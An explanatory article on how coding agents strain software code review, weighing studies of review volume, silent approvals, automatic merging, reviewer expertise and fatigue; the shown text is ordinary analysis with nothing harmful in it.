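# Deciding which AI-generated code changes get expert review

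## What code review does and who can do it

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed edit to a program before the edit becomes part of the shared code. Many companies and open-source projects practise it in some form, and at Google it is one of the few procedures that every engineer has to follow. The formal version dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described "code inspections", in which a group met and went through a program line by line. Inspections caught defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule. Most organisations have since moved to a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read the edit on a screen when they have time and type comments next to the lines that bother them.

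The lighter form of review worked while people wrote nearly all the code. Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit whole edits with little step-by-step direction, now produce code faster than the engineers who understand it can read it. Organisations have begun to choose which edits an expert reviews and which go in after automated checks or a glance. Engineers call this sorting *triage*, a term from emergency medicine. Doing it sensibly requires some understanding of what review achieves and who can do it.

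### From a proposed edit to running software

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to alter how the site calculates delivery charges. She edits a private copy of the code and, when she is done, bundles the edits with a short description of what they do and why. The bundle is a *change*. GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

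Automated tools check the change first. Tests run the program on inputs with known answers and fail if the program's answers are wrong. Static analysers scan the code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of Google that used the logs of some nine million changes, reports 110 analysers in the company's checking system. A failed test stops the change unless the engineer explicitly overrides it, while an analyser's warning may appear only as a comment.

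The developer then picks a reviewer, or a tool suggests one. The reviewer compares the new lines with the old and writes comments, and the developer answers them or revises the code. This repeats until the reviewer is satisfied, though at Google more than 80% of changes took at most one round. The reviewer then approves the change, which at Google means tagging it "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

An approval alone doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates *substantive reviews*, which include at least one comment written by a person, from *silent approvals*, which have none. A competent reviewer may read ten clean lines and have nothing to add, and Sadowski and colleagues found that most changes at Google, years before coding agents, drew no comment beyond the approval itself. But a silent approval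 looks the same if the reviewer clicked the button without reading, so the quality of review is hard to measure. *Review coverage*, the share of changes that get any human review, counts silent approvals in both cases.

Once the change has its approvals, the engineer *merges* it, adding it to the shared codebase. Meta's engineers call this "landing" a change. *Automatic merging* means merging a change on the basis of machine checks alone, without a person's approval. The merged code goes out to customers with the next release, which may be minutes or weeks away. If customers in Norway then pay for delivery twice, and engineers trace the failure to this change, they have an *incident*. A common first response is a *revert*, a new change that undoes the old one.

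Review is therefore one layer of defence among several. Google treats it this way and says it doesn't need to be perfect to be worth doing.

### What reviewers find, and what else they do

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared why people at Microsoft review code with what they write in their reviews. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers as they reviewed changes, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the managers and 44% of the programmers, but defects were the subject of only 78 of the 570 comments (14%), which ranked them fourth. The most common comments, at 29%, were suggestions for tidying the code, such as making it more readable or deleting unused parts, followed by questions and answers about what the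 change was for.

The defects that reviewers did raise were mostly small. Sixty-five were logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a case the author hadn't considered. Six were high-level problems, and five were security problems. Managers had said they wanted review to catch design errors too. Bacchelli and Bird warned that relying on review in this way for quality assurance "may be fraught".

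The 14% is a share of comments, not of defects. Nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, so the study couldn't measure how many the reviewers missed. The share also doesn't reflect the value of the comments, since one that prevents a loss of customer data is worth more than fifty about variable names. The sample left out threads with a single comment and everything that reviewers and authors settled in person, which they did often. The study supports the fairly modest claim that reviewers expect to spend their effort on defects and mostly comment on other things. A much smaller survey at Google had a similar result. Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 engineers about a recent change, and two said the reviewer's comments had found a bug.

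Reviewers judge design as well as look for defects, so an organisation needs more from review than the cheapest way to find defects. Reviewers consider whether the new code belongs in this part of the codebase, whether the team will be able to maintain it, and whether a simpler approach would do. Tests help little with these questions, because badly placed code can still produce correct results. Reviewers seem to be doing more of this work now. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of the subset of about 320 who were asked how review had changed, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

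Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which was close to its original purpose at Google. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed the early employee who introduced review there, whose main aim was to force developers to write code that others could understand. The employee also hoped that more than one person would know each piece of the code. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary, and Google still holds that checking correctness is not the main benefit it gets from review. Review may now do less teaching, since 62% of developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues agreed that it felt less like mentoring. They split 43% to 38% on whether review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, too small a difference to support a conclusion either way.

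Accountability is harder to observe because it leaves little trace in the code. An engineer who approves a colleague's change shares some responsibility for it, and authors have a reason to take care when they know a colleague will read their code. The engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) felt answerable to their team for the quality of what they submitted, which the study likens to a social contract. When a language model reviewed their code, they felt answerable mainly to their own professional standards. Automatic merging removes the colleague from the process, however good the tests are.

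### Why one reviewer can't stand in for another

Much of this depends on knowing the code around the change. In the delivery charges example, the new formula may be correct and still cause trouble, because the refunds system reads the same figure and treats it as including tax. A newcomer couldn't learn that from the edited lines.

The developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said their main difficulty was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, chiefly deeper and more detailed. The programmers also rated finding defects as needing the most understanding, well above tidying. That would explain the odd mix of comments, since a reviewer who doesn't know the code can still object to a variable name. Some interviewees admitted that outside their own code they looked only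 for obvious bugs. All of this is self-reported, and Bacchelli and Bird didn't test whether familiar reviewers caught more defects, but the survey, interviews and comments are reasonably consistent.

An *expert reviewer* is a person who knows the affected code, or a specialism such as security, well enough to judge the change. Google's rules include part of this distinction. For each change, another engineer must confirm that the code is comprehensible and does what its author claims. The change also needs approval from an owner, who has authority over that directory of the codebase, and from an engineer who has passed the company's training in the style of the programming language. One person usually meets all three requirements, and a senior author who owns the code needs only a colleague's agreement. An intern's change needs more than another intern's approval.

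People with that knowledge are scarce, and they do much of the reviewing. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) examined the history of five large open-source projects, including Rust (a programming language) and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines). The busiest 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews on average, with a range of 75% to 84% across the projects. The median reviewer took part in two to four reviews a month, while a reviewer at the 95th percentile took part in 25 to 51.

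Hajari and colleagues also counted how many active developers knew each file. About 80% of files had at most one such developer when only people who had written part of the file counted, and this fell to 33% when past reviewers counted too. This is decent evidence that review spreads knowledge, but the drop probably overstates the effect, because anyone who approved a change counted as knowing its files, even if they approved it without reading it.

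It is not known whether the 80/20 pattern holds inside companies, as Hajari and colleagues acknowledge. Open-source projects attract many people who contribute briefly and leave, which by itself would make the regulars look dominant. At Google, the median developer reviewed four changes a week and 80% of reviewers handled fewer than ten. That looks more even than the open-source pattern, but these figures don't show what share of the work the busiest people did. A heavy reviewing load doesn't always reflect expertise, either, since some people get more requests because they answer quickly. The concentration still matters for triage, because a company with 500 engineers may have only four who can judge a change to its payment code. Software that recommends reviewers can share the work more evenly among those four, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified reviewers.

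### The balance that agents upset

*Review capacity* is the number of changes that reviewers can inspect properly in a given time. Experts complained of overload long before AI, but on the whole capacity grew along with the work, because each new developer both wrote and reviewed changes. Sadowski and colleagues studied code review at Google between 2014 and 2016. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. The median change altered 24 lines, and reviews typically finished in under four hours, including waiting time. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing other people's changes. Writing changes took longer than reviewing them, so a few hours of review a week was enough to keep up.

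Coding agents increase the number of code changes but not the number of people who can review them. At the company He and colleagues studied, the volume of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

Slow writing also helped authors understand their changes. Someone who had spent two days on a change could usually tell a reviewer why a strange-looking line was there. When an agent writes the change, the engineer who submits it may not know. Newman and colleagues asked developers whether they met authors who could not explain or justify a change more or less often than before AI-assisted writing. Of those who answered, 49% said more often and 26% said less often. When the author can't explain a change, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning alone, which requires more of the knowledge that only a few people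 have.

Organisations disagree about whether people should review AI-generated code. Newman and colleagues describe two extremes. StrongDM, a company, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code, while guidelines from the Debian project and the security group OWASP require human review of every change. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used engineering blogs and Reddit threads to build a theory in which review is the point where a team determines whether agents help or harm its software. They argue that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. Because their sources are opinions, this is a hypothesis that still needs testing, but it implies that both extremes are flawed, since treating every change the same way prevents a team from directing its expertise to the changes that most need it.

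*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of how developers review code from language models, describes review effort as spread without regard to risk. An expert who spends the morning reviewing forty routine renamings can't spend it on the one change that could corrupt customer records. Expert hours are limited, so teams have to decide which changes should get them.

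## How agents change the amount of review work

Coding agents can add to reviewers' work by producing more changes and by producing changes that take longer to judge. The most detailed evidence on both comes from He and colleagues' study of a mid-sized business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer per month. They could use commercial AI coding tools with no spending limit. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of changes written by AI rose from almost zero to about 90%, according to the company's own labels.

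### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

The company was also growing, it had opened hundreds of new code repositories, and everyone knew about the target, so a simple before-and-after comparison would reveal little about the effect of AI. He and colleagues therefore used a method economists call *staggered difference-in-differences*.

Suppose a developer submits 20 changes a month before she starts using AI and 30 afterwards, a rise of 50%. Over the same period, colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same go from 20 changes to 24, a rise of 20%, perhaps because a product launch was coming. The estimated effect of AI is only the part of her rise that her colleagues didn't share. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, or a 25% rise. "Staggered" means that developers took up the tools in different months, so the method repeats the comparison for each group that started in the same month.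 Anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a holiday or an email from the boss, cancels out.

The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. The records partly support this because adopters' output was not growing faster than their colleagues' in the months before they started using AI. But the records can't rule out that some adopters decided to work harder in the same month they started using the tools.

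By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the old level by April 2026. The raw increase was 2.09 times, from 21 changes a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The gap between the two figures comes mostly from a surge in early 2026 among both users and non-users of AI. Better models and AI review bots could have caused the surge, or it could have had nothing to do with AI. He and colleagues say they can't tell from their data where in that range the true effect lies, and stricter versions of the method give smaller estimates, partly because hardly any non-adopters were left for comparison. The raw figure is the relevant one for the amount of review work, because reviewers had to deal with 44 changes a month per active developer whatever the cause.

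He et al. found that the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the lines each developer altered in a month rose from about 5,200 to 12,500. Developers were therefore not just meeting the target by splitting the same work into smaller changes, which would have raised the count without adding much for reviewers to read. The extra work was not mostly routine either. At the level of AI use in April 2026, new features per developer were up 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. These categories are approximate because they are based on the titles of the changes, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

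Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. People who knew the newer code probably had the most extra reviewing to do.

### How the company absorbed the extra changes

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, partly because of new staff. Output per developer roughly doubled, so the number of active authors must have grown about 1.5 times. The number of reviewers grew by the same factor, since new staff took up reviewing at about the same rate as writing, as they would have done before AI. The load on each reviewer doubled because developers were writing twice as much.

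The company dealt with this mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the mandate. Substantive reviews, in which a person left a written comment, fell from 39% of changes to 21%, and silent approvals stayed at about half.

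These are shares of a total that tripled. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the company had 310 a year or so later. Of the original 100, people commented on about 39, approved 50 silently and didn't review 11. Of the later 310, they commented on about 65, approved 146 silently and didn't review 99. These counts are rough, because the shares and the growth figure may start from slightly different months, but they suggest that reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, while the number that no person looked at grew about ninefold.

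The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of attention for detailed review, though the logs don't record how carefully anyone read the changes they approved without comment.

He and colleagues report these review trends only as description, not as difference-in-differences estimates. The shift to automated review reached the whole company at once, whether or not a change's author used AI, so there was no comparison group. The timing is consistent with extra volume displacing human review, but it could also be explained by the company deciding to rely on AI reviewers anyway.

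Waiting times make the first reading more likely. He and colleagues tracked the time from a developer's first saved edit to the merge. The 90th percentile for all merged changes rose to 66 hours in 2025 and had fallen again by early 2026. Among changes with a substantive human review, it peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer changes received that kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

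Other evidence on workload is thinner but points the same way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that rise to coding agents. If the two figures describe the same sort of change, each developer was sending reviewers about three times as much code as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. These are Meta's own figures, from a paper presenting the system it built to merge low-risk changes automatically.

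*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in that second answer. A 25% rise is much smaller than the doubling that He and colleagues recorded, so their company may be well ahead of most.

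### What a flat revert rate can't show

The share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as human review fell. We would expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting more bad changes through. He et al. take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but the figure can't support a much stronger conclusion.

A steady revert rate can hide a rise in the number of bad changes. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer went up by about 1.4 times, but the share of changes reverted held steady because the number of other changes also grew. Customers are affected by the number of failures, and the company had more bad changes to undo than before.

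The figure also leaves out a lot of harm. Engineers revert a change when something visibly breaks and they can quickly trace the cause. When a fault turns up weeks later, with other work built on top of it, they are more likely to write a fix. They may never revert a change that works but makes the code harder to maintain, or one that opens a security hole nobody has used yet. He and colleagues had no incident records, and they say their measures also don't cover defects or maintainability.

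They did look for follow-up fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, which suggests that people using AI were busier in general, not just with fixes. The data didn't show which files each change touched, so a "follow-up fix" might have been unrelated to the earlier change. The check would also miss fixes by anyone other than the author.

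The study counts how many changes are reverts but doesn't link each revert to the change it undid, so it can't show whether changes that nobody reviewed failed more often than those an expert discussed. It therefore doesn't show that the reviews lost when coverage fell by 21 points were worthless. The company may have let its safest changes skip human review, and a revert rate wouldn't capture much of what reviewers contribute, such as better design and wider knowledge of the code.

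### The Harvard study of several hundred firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Chen and Stratton of Harvard (2026), covers multiple firms, so it is better evidence of what usually happens than a study of one company. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' code changes, progress on planned tasks, calendars and use of AI tools. Like He and colleagues, Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, but they compared firms rather than developers. Buying an AI tool involves legal approval, security checks and pilot projects, and the time these take varies between firms for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firms are growing. Firms that adopted late, or not at all, can therefore serve as a comparison for those that adopted early.

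The paper's figures have changed between versions as the data have grown. Woodruff (2026) gives the figures for 14 November 2026 in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a newsletter essay about the update.

| | Version of 4 August 2026 | Version of 14 November 2026, from Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
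| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted after adopting agents | +23% | +35.7% |
| Planned tasks completed | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

These effects are specific to agents. In the August version, earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types, raised the number of changes by only 5%, and that increase could have been due to chance.

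Review became slower and more demanding after firms adopted agents. According to Woodruff's account of the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Both of these increases are larger than the overall one, so they presumably come from separate estimates. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton had reported in August that a larger share of changes needed revision.

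Firms responded by shifting labour from coding to review. The November version estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. This shift happened mostly within the existing workforce, since the August version found no effect on overall employment and could rule out a decline of more than 2.9%. About 79% of the firms had also adopted AI reviewers, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

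In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so the extra reviewers couldn't be just anyone. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, recounts an interview from the study in which a junior engineer described a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes. That colleague had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. On a team like that, a faster coding agent mostly increases the number of changes waiting for review.

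It's less clear how much more work firms finished with the extra code. Chen and Stratton measure finished work by tasks resolved in Jira, a program that teams use to track what they plan to build, because a team normally closes a task once the code is running for customers. In the August version, they found no significant increase and ruled out a gain above 12%. In the November version, they estimated a gain of 13.7%, just above that limit. The result moved from no measurable gain to perhaps a small one with five more months of data and a different set of firms, so neither number deserves much weight yet. In both versions, finished work grew by far less than code. Larger tasks don't seem to explain the gap, since in August they also estimated how long each task would take an engineer and found no change on average.

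### How gains shrink between code and release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the same shrinkage through more stages. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone and submit whole changes.

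With all three in use, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They touched 3.9 times as many files, made 2.5 times as many changes, and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. They published only 1.3 times as many releases, meaning packaged versions ready for people to use.

Reviewers don't account for all of the decline, because the steepest drop comes between lines and files, before anyone has asked for a review. AI tools write long code, and some of those lines would never have been worth a person's time to write. Releases are also a crude measure, since one with five new features counts the same as one with a single fix. Review is one of several human steps between a submitted change and a release, along with design decisions and coordination, and Demirer and colleagues don't isolate its share of the drop. Most of the data come from public projects, so the figures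 may not apply to software that companies write for internal use.

They explain the pattern by saying that AI output and human effort are *complements*, meaning that each is worth little without the other. They put the *elasticity of substitution* between the two at 0.25. This measures how readily one input can replace another, as the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of the two when their relative price changes by 1%. At 0.25, a firm would use only about 2.5% less review per unit of code if an hour of review became 10% more expensive relative to code. An elasticity of zero would mean fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With an elasticity above 1, plentiful code could largely make up for scarce review.

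The effect on output is easier to see from the formula that Demirer and colleagues use. Suppose AI multiplies the code arriving at some stage by a factor $A$, and human effort at that stage stays the same. The stage's output then grows by the factor

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution and $\theta$ says how heavily the stage depends on incoming code as opposed to human effort. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $\rho$ is $-3$. Take a stage that leans equally on both, so that $\theta = 0.5$. (The value is only for illustration.) Doubling the incoming code then raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by just under 26%, and an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing beyond that. If the elasticity were 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, a tenfold increase would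 more than triple it, and there'd be no ceiling.

The ceiling depends on human effort staying fixed. The Harvard firms moved labour into review, which raises the ceiling. It also depends on the model's assumption that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, except where AI has taken over a stage completely. A company that merges changes without human review is betting that it can treat the stage as fully automated, which in the model removes the limit at that stage. In practice this works only if the unreviewed changes are good enough to use, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used the resulting apps. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

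Chen and Stratton simulated how much the review bottleneck could limit software output over five years. According to Woodruff's account of the November version, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and small errors in a growth rate become large ones over five years. They do suggest how much a firm might think it has to gain from faster review.

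Woodruff worries about how managers will use the average time to approval. A firm can lower it by writing smaller changes and better tests, so that a person understands each change sooner. It can also do so by approving more changes automatically. A manager watching only the average couldn't tell which had happened.

### Why the two studies disagree about review

At the company He and colleagues studied, a growing share of changes were merged with little or no human discussion. In the Harvard sample, reviewers took longer and wrote more. Woodruff argued that most teams using AI rubber-stamp changes, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version.

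The two findings conflict less than they appear to because they use different measures. He and colleagues report the share of changes that got any comment, while Chen and Stratton report the average number of comments, which can rise even when many changes get none. When He and colleagues compared AI-labelled changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. So even where review was declining overall, AI-written changes seem to have taken more of reviewers' time than comparable changes.

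Their regressions also contain a more striking figure, though it is less reliable than the 9%. After the mandate, average comments on a developer's changes rose by about 40%, close to the rise across the Harvard firms. Since the share of changes with any comment nearly halved, each change that people did discuss would have to have drawn more than twice as many comments as before, which is a suspiciously large increase. He and his colleagues tried to exclude comments written by bots, but use of AI reviewers grew sharply during the same months, and some of their comments may have been counted.

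Automatic approval explains part of the remaining disagreement, because a rule that lets changes merge without a person lowers human coverage by definition. It can't explain all of it, though. Among the changes that people at the company did review, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. If automatic approval had removed the easy changes first, the ones left for people should have been harder and drawn comments more often. The Harvard data also suggest that having AI reviewers doesn't by itself reduce human review, since many of those firms had them while people still did most of the reviewing. The effect probably depends on whether a firm accepts the AI's approval in place of a person's.

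The company's throughput target may also have made reviewers more lenient. An engineer with a goal for merged changes has less reason to spend time questioning a colleague's changes, and a manager has less reason to ask for that scrutiny. He and colleagues found little sign that people gamed the count, but they checked whether the extra output was real work, not whether the target affected how strictly people reviewed. With one company and one announcement date, no analysis could separate the target's effect from that of the AI reviewers that spread in the same months. Some of the Harvard firms must also have had targets, and comparing review at firms with and without one would be a much better test.

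Review may have become heavier across the Harvard firms because agents submit worse first drafts, which reviewers have to send back more often. Pipeline Mag reports that requests for revision nearly doubled in the August version while the size of changes stayed flat, which fits worse drafts better than longer ones. The article also offers another possible explanation, that firms tightened their approval rules after outages. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-written code after AI-written changes caused outages. A single interview shows that such rules exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

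At the other company, AI-labelled changes went through no more rounds of revision than other changes. Its agents may have written better drafts, but reviewers have to find a problem before they ask for another round, so a company that reviews less closely will also record fewer revisions. Even if poor drafts explain why careful review takes longer, they can't explain why one company did proportionally less of it.

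*Sample selection* skews the two studies in opposite directions. Woodruff points out that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, which would make the Harvard sample look better than the industry. The company in He et al. is unusual in having unlimited AI budgets, many new repositories and a public target. It may show the effect of pushing AI about as hard as a firm can, while the Harvard average may show the effect of more gradual adoption.

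The two results may differ because the increases differed in size. In the Harvard firms, the number of changes rose by 35.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%, slightly more than enough to keep pace. At the single company, the number of changes tripled and the number of reviewers rose by half. A firm can probably absorb a third more changes by asking engineers to write less and review more. It's much harder to see how it could absorb three times as many that way, particularly if only a few people know each part of the code.

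This explanation is plausible, but it compares two different measures. The threefold rise is raw growth, including the effects of new staff and any other changes at the company. The 35.7% is an estimate of what adopting agents added beyond the trend at other firms, and the raw growth in changes at the Harvard firms may well have been higher. Subtracting the trend at other firms also affects the findings about review. If adopters and non-adopters alike were loosening their review standards, difference-in-differences would remove that trend from the Harvard results, but the simple trends that He and colleagues report would still include it. An average over 655 firms can also hide a minority where review has collapsed. The most useful addition to the Harvard data would be the share of changes at each firm that merged without any human review, compared with the growth in that firm's total number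 of changes.

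## What overload does to a reviewer's scrutiny

A reviewer with twice as many changes to read will probably read some less carefully. Engineers tend to use the word "fatigue" for at least four different effects. A single change can contain more code than a person can take in. A reviewer can work through so many changes in a row that the later ones get less thought. Someone who has approved an agent's work fifty times without trouble may stop checking it closely. And people who search for something rare tend to miss it, even when they are well rested.

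These effects need different remedies. Splitting up large changes doesn't help a reviewer who trusts an agent too much, and rest doesn't change how rare serious defects are. Any of the four effects could explain the growing number of silent approvals at the company with the doubling target.

### Too much code at once

A reviewer judging a change has to keep several things in mind at once, such as what a function now returns and which other files rely on the old behaviour. Working memory holds only a few such items. As a change grows, the reviewer loses track of the earlier parts or skims the later ones to finish in a reasonable time.

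AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the 2006 Cisco study that produced the best-known limits on review size. SmartBear, whose review software Cisco was using, ran the study and wrote the summary. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing product, and the software logged each change's size, the time people spent on it and the defects they recorded. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

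SmartBear measured how well reviews worked by defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply in changes of more than 200 lines, so SmartBear recommends a limit of 200 and an absolute maximum of 400. It also advises reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suspects that anyone going faster than 1,000 isn't really looking at the code. It limits sessions to an hour, largely because 400 lines take an hour to read at 400 lines an hour.

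Defect density is a poor measure of scrutiny because it also depends on how many defects the code contained. A 2,000-line change may consist mostly of mechanical edits, with few defects per line to find. SmartBear noticed a similar ambiguity in the about 15% of reviews where the author had annotated the change beforehand. Reviewers found almost no defects in those changes, either because the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes or because the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and decided that the authors had caught the mistakes. The article describes no similar check for large changes and, as SmartBear admits, leaves out the statistical methods.

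The study supports the rule of thumb that people who rush through hundreds of lines find few defects, but it doesn't support an exact cut-off, especially for AI-written code, which may have different defects in different places. Cisco's own developers can't have kept to the limit very strictly, since the totals imply an average of 1,280 lines per review, though a few enormous changes could account for that. A size limit also wouldn't affect most of the new work, since the median change at the company with the doubling target had grown to only 61 lines.

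The order in which reviewers see files provides better evidence that attention runs out partway through a change. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, so a file's position has little to do with its importance. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 changes in popular open-source Java projects and found that files further down the list drew fewer comments. This held after they adjusted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The last adjustment matters because tests often come late in the alphabet.

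Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short files. They had planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and they swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level. Of the 56 people who saw it in the first file, 34 found it, compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it in the last file, where the odds of finding it were 64% lower. The other bug was a missing instruction that made the program charge British customers twice for shipping. It was found by 26 of the 50 people who saw it in the first file and 24 of the 56 who saw it in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

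File position clearly mattered for one bug and perhaps not for the other. It may have mattered more for the discount bug because reviewers had to compare the code with its written description to find it, while an experienced reviewer can spot a missing instruction from the shape of the code. Although the whole change had no more than about 300 lines, within SmartBear's maximum, participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Around three quarters of them didn't believe that position had affected what they found, so reviewers may be bad at noticing when their own attention slips.

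*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 330,343 changes from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a twenty-file change are about a fifth of those for a file in a two-file change.

The link to actual bugs is much weaker. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if the next change to touch it was a bug fix, and by that measure the rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. The measure is crude, because the next fix may well concern an older bug, and the effect is tiny by the usual statistical standards. Small changes weren't the safest, either. The rate was above 60% for changes of two or three files, 35% for changes of ten, and above 59% for changes of more than twenty. Rahman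 and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Many small changes may also be quick patches to code that already had problems and soon needed another patch.

They also found that the files with later bug fixes had been slightly more likely to draw comments during review. Reviewers presumably comment more on difficult code, and difficult code breaks more often. This is another reason to be wary of using comments to measure scrutiny.

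*Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati, January 2026) describes what may be the same problem at Salesforce, a business software company. The amount of code had grown by about 30%, and changes often exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. The time people spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off or even fell, which the two engineers took as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with them. That's plausible, but large AI-written changes could also contain more repetitive code that needs less reading. Salesforce published no data, and the article introduces the review system the company built in response.

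### Long queues and back-to-back reviews

Even if every change is small, a long queue could harm reviews in two ways. The reviewer may hurry because other people are waiting, or may tire from making so many decisions. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, call the second case *decision fatigue*, a term from psychology. On this account, making many decisions in a short time uses up a limited mental resource, and people then pay less attention, act on impulse or put decisions off. The underlying theory, ego depletion, is contested in psychology. Jetzen and colleagues assume that it applies to code review, and they designed tools to counter the fatigue, such as a cap on reviews per person. They tested whether eight people found the tools usable, but did not test whether the participants were tired or reviewed any better.

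The main field evidence on workload is an older study, *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), in which Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined 28,127 reviews from a year of work at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They identified reviews that had missed a bug by working backwards from later bug fixes. For each fix, they found the earlier change that had last altered the lines the fix removed or replaced. They blamed that change for the bug unless it was merged after someone had reported the bug. By this method, 54% of the reviews had missed a bug.

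Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers with more pending requests were more likely to miss a bug, both in the project as a whole and in all three of the large modules examined separately. Less experienced reviewers also missed more bugs. The models adjusted for the size of the change and several other features.

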